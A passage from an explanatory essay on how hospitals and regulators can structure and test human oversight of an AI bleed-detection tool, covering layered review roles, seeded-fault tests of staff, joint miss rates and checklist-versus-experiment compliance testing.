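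If two bleeds a month go undiagnosed and senior radiologists re-read one scan in 20, they will come across one of those bleeds about every ten months. Re-reading all 200 scans from the new machine's first month would take about 17 hours, at five minutes each, and a second reader would see both of that month's undiagnosed bleeds straight away. A hospital should therefore concentrate its re-reading on whatever has just changed.

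### Adding AI to the hierarchy

Economists have since added AI to Garicano's model. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023), AI agents that know as much as ordinary workers take over routine work, and the most knowledgeable people help with the problems the agents can't solve. If the agents know as much as experts, the least knowledgeable people take their problems to AI instead. In *The Turing Valley* (2024), people and AI can be good at different things, so together they can solve problems neither could solve alone. AI tries each problem first and passes the ones it can't solve to people.

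A bleed-detection tool can't refer a bleed it hasn't detected. Xu and colleagues model a situation closer to this one by assuming that the AI's errors look like correct answers. In one version of their model, AI handles every problem up to difficulty *r*, and workers check all its answers. A worker can check only answers to problems she could have solved herself, so her knowledge must be at least *r*.

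Checking an answer takes a fraction *v* of the time needed to do the task by hand, and correcting a wrong one takes a fraction *c*. If the AI is wrong in a share *h* of cases, the best level of knowledge is *r* or the following, whichever is higher, up to a maximum of 1:

*x* (without AI) / [(1 − *r*) + (*v* + *hc*)*r*]

The denominator is the workers' time that each problem now requires. As it shrinks, the firm employs fewer workers, and hiring more knowledgeable ones becomes cheaper. With the earlier numbers and *v* = 0.4, *c* = 0.8 and *h* = 0.1, the best level of worker knowledge rises from 0.41 without AI to 0.55 when AI handles half the problems. When AI handles 70%, the formula gives 0.64, but workers need a level of 0.7 to check the AI's answers.

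Whether AI lets an organisation hire less knowledgeable workers depends on where it uses the AI. Xu and colleagues find that firms can do so if the AI answers questions that workers would otherwise take to an expert. But a hospital whose tool reads scans before the radiologist does uses AI earlier in the process, and can't save money by replacing its radiologists with people who know less.

Even the higher requirement is a minimum, because Xu and colleagues assume that workers with enough knowledge catch every error. That assumption is too optimistic, since very experienced radiologists have followed wrong suggestions on mammograms.

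### What each layer could know about the bleed-detection tool

The table below combines two of the arrangements, so each layer learns its neighbours' blind spots and passes exceptions to the layer above. It is a worked proposal for one tool in one hospital, not an established standard.

| | Operator: radiologist on duty | Reviewer: senior radiologist, safety officer | Auditor | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
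| Task | How to read a head scan without the tool | How to settle doubtful diagnoses (senior radiologist); which errors harm patients (safety officer) | How to get reliable diagnoses from independent radiologists | Which diagnostic errors cause serious harm |
| System's failures | A short, current list of weak spots, with example scans | Error rates for each scanner, type of bleed and software version | How to look for failures that are not on the list | Failures at other hospitals that use the tool |
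| Local context | Which scanner made the image | Planned changes to scanners, software and staffing | How staff really work, including at night | How hospitals differ from the maker's test conditions |
| Adjacent layer | Reviewers re-read few scans and see mostly totals | Radiologists can't see patterns across cases; auditors visit rarely | Reviewers may never recheck scans that everyone called clear; regulators may read only the summary | Auditors test a sample, at one point in time |
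| May leave to others | How the network works; statistics | How the maker trained the network; the details of the law | Reading scans; treating patients | Reading scans; daily monitoring |
| Must report | Any suspected pattern, even after two or three cases | Changes in the tool's errors, to radiologists and the maker; serious harm, to the regulator | What the audit did not test, as well as what it found | Warnings, to every hospital that uses the tool |

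When the hospital orders the new scanner, the safety officer warns the radiologists that their list of the tool's weak spots may not apply to the new scanner's images. Senior radiologists re-read the first month's scans and find that the tool misses bleeds near the base of the skull. The officer adds this to the list and tells the maker. The auditor includes scans from the new machine in the next test or states in the report that the test left them out. If the misses have caused serious harm, the regulator also hears of it and can warn other hospitals with the same scanner.

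Local context can be easy to overlook. Gaube and colleagues note that hospitals sometimes send after-hours scans to an outside company, which may use a different AI tool. A list of weak spots in the hospital's tool could then mislead the company's radiologists.

### Writing down who does what

Gaube and colleagues provide a template for documenting an oversight arrangement. Users describe the work, including the AI system's known failures, and each oversight layer's purpose, tools, authority, skills and reporting routes. They also record how each layer monitors, assesses risk, decides and intervenes. The researchers tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and head CT.

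In the hiring example, an AI system transcribes applicants' recorded interviews and scores their suitability from 0 to 100%. Poor sound leads to transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and these errors can lower their scores. A hiring manager checks whether the score is usable for each applicant. A technician watches how the system treats groups of applicants over time, and compliance officers decide whether reported problems concern fairness.

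Completing the template exposed a risk of diffused responsibility between two designated overseers. Gaube and colleagues don't identify the two, but in the completed template both the technician and the compliance officers can stop the system, and everyone is supposed to act at their own discretion and report to the others. The technician might see scores fall for one group, send a warning and expect the compliance officers to stop the system, while they wait for the technician to do it. The organisation could prevent this by naming one person who must stop the system when the difference between groups passes a set limit.

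The template has no separate field for what a neighbouring layer tends to miss, so a hospital would have to add one. The four examples show that researchers can use the template to find unclear responsibilities, but not whether an organisation that completes it catches more errors.

### Testing people with seeded faults

A hospital can test whether its staff know enough by using *seeded faults*, known errors that it places among real cases to see who catches them. The idea is decades old. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, quotes the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who wrote in 1964 that people had often suggested inserting artificial signals to improve the work of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

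Airports call the fake weapons in their X-ray images *threat image projection*. In *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain that screeners get a message when they find a fake threat or fail to find it in time. They also get one if they raise an alarm when the machine has added nothing. Managers can use the records to compare working conditions as well as people. CASRA's *Science Security* (2024) describes a study that used 669,168 decisions by 1,706 screeners to compare two work settings, one quieter and less stressful than the other.

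Seeded faults also change the performance they measure. As Cymek explains, people are more likely to miss things they rarely see, and airports add fake threats partly to make threats less rare. Screeners may therefore do better with the fakes than without them.

In a hospital, the software could add old scans with confirmed bleeds to the radiologist's worklist, unflagged, and identify them as tests after the radiologist has written a report but before anyone acts on it. Tests of other layers need different faults. A manager could give the safety officer a monthly report with altered figures for one scanner, or give the auditor a copy of the tool with a known defect. A regulator could test its own staff with invented incident reports that come from several hospitals but share one cause.

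Small tests measure an individual's skill imprecisely. A radiologist who catches 80% of such bleeds on average could easily score anywhere from 60% to 95% on 20 seeded scans. The hospital will get a more reliable result by combining the scores of a whole department.

### Counting the failures that get past everyone

Separate scores for each layer can hide a serious weakness because they don't show how often the layers miss the same failures. Suppose that in each of two hospitals, radiologists miss 20 of 100 seeded bleeds, and second readers who examine the same scans also miss 20. Both readers might miss the same four bleeds in one hospital and the same 16 in the other. The useful figure is the *joint miss rate*, the share of failures that every layer misses, which is 4% in the first hospital and 16% in the second.

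To measure it, the hospital has to follow each seeded fault through the chain and record whether it reached each layer and whether anyone there recognised it. If most of the faults the radiologists miss never reach the second readers, training the second readers more will make almost no difference. If the faults do reach the second readers and still go unrecognised, the hospital should look at the second readers' knowledge and workload, and at whether they saw the first verdict.

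Even if none of 100 seeded faults gets past every layer, the true joint miss rate could be as high as 3%.

### Checklists or experiments

Regulators face a similar choice when they check whether human oversight meets the AI Act's requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with experiments. A checklist might cover whether the overseer has had adequate training and been told about automation bias, and whether the system has a stop button. In an experiment, overseers would work with the system for a time, and the regulator would measure whether they notice its errors and override the right outputs.

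Checklists take few resources, but an organisation can complete one without having effective oversight. Experiments provide direct evidence, but they require expertise in psychology or related fields, and their results may not apply in other settings. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result.

A clear checklist result can still be misleading, so an experiment can be worth running even when the result is clear. The doctors in Pakistan who were misled by flawed AI advice would all have passed a checklist item about training. A regulator could use checklists for most organisations and require seeded-fault tests from a random sample, including some with perfect checklist scores.

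### Training costs and staff turnover

Learning about neighbouring layers takes little time compared with general training. In a department of 40 radiologists, two one-hour sessions a year would take 80 hours in total, while a 20-hour course for everyone would take 800. Two seeded scans a day, at five minutes each, would add about 60 hours a year across the department. The hospital would also need someone to prepare the scans and keep the list of weak spots current, and a small hospital might have to share that person with other hospitals.

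Staff turnover is a harder problem. If a fifth of the staff leave each year, only about half of those who learned about a problem will remain after three years. Written lists help, but some expertise is *tacit*, meaning people acquire it through practice and can't fully put it into words. A collection of scans that the tool got wrong can pass on more of this expertise than a description. New radiologists could work through the collection before their first night shift, which would also show the hospital how much they already know.

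### Artificial faults and changing systems

People may learn to recognize the artificial look of seeded faults instead of learning to spot real ones. *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection (TIP)* (2020) describes this difficulty for three-dimensional baggage scans, where a fake object must not overlap with anything in the bag and must show the same kinds of image distortion as the real objects around it. Hospitals can avoid much of this by using real scans of past patients. But scans from the old machine may look different from those from the new one, and the hospital will need time to collect enough confirmed bleeds from the new machine.

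A more serious limitation is that people can plant only the kinds of failure they have thought of. A hospital can partly make up for this by having an outsider choose some of the faults and by including kinds that aren't on the radiologists' list. If radiologists catch 90% of the listed faults but only 40% of the others, they are probably relying on the list and would be poorly prepared for a new failure.

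The system may also change before anyone has finished testing the people who oversee it. A department that uses two seeded scans a day needs 50 days to collect 100 results. If the maker updates the tool every month, those results will always mix versions. The hospital can rerun the tool on stored scans within hours of an update to see which errors are new, but learning whether radiologists notice them takes longer.

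The hospital has no stored scans from a new scanner. It could run the tool in the background and hide the flags until it has compared the output with, say, 50 confirmed bleeds. At 20 bleeds a month, this would take two and a half months, during which patients would lose the tool's help. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much the tool normally helps and how quickly radiologists can read the scans without it. An organisation that uses a language model over the internet may not have this option if the provider can change the model without notice. It would need a contract that lets it keep the old version until it has tested the new one.
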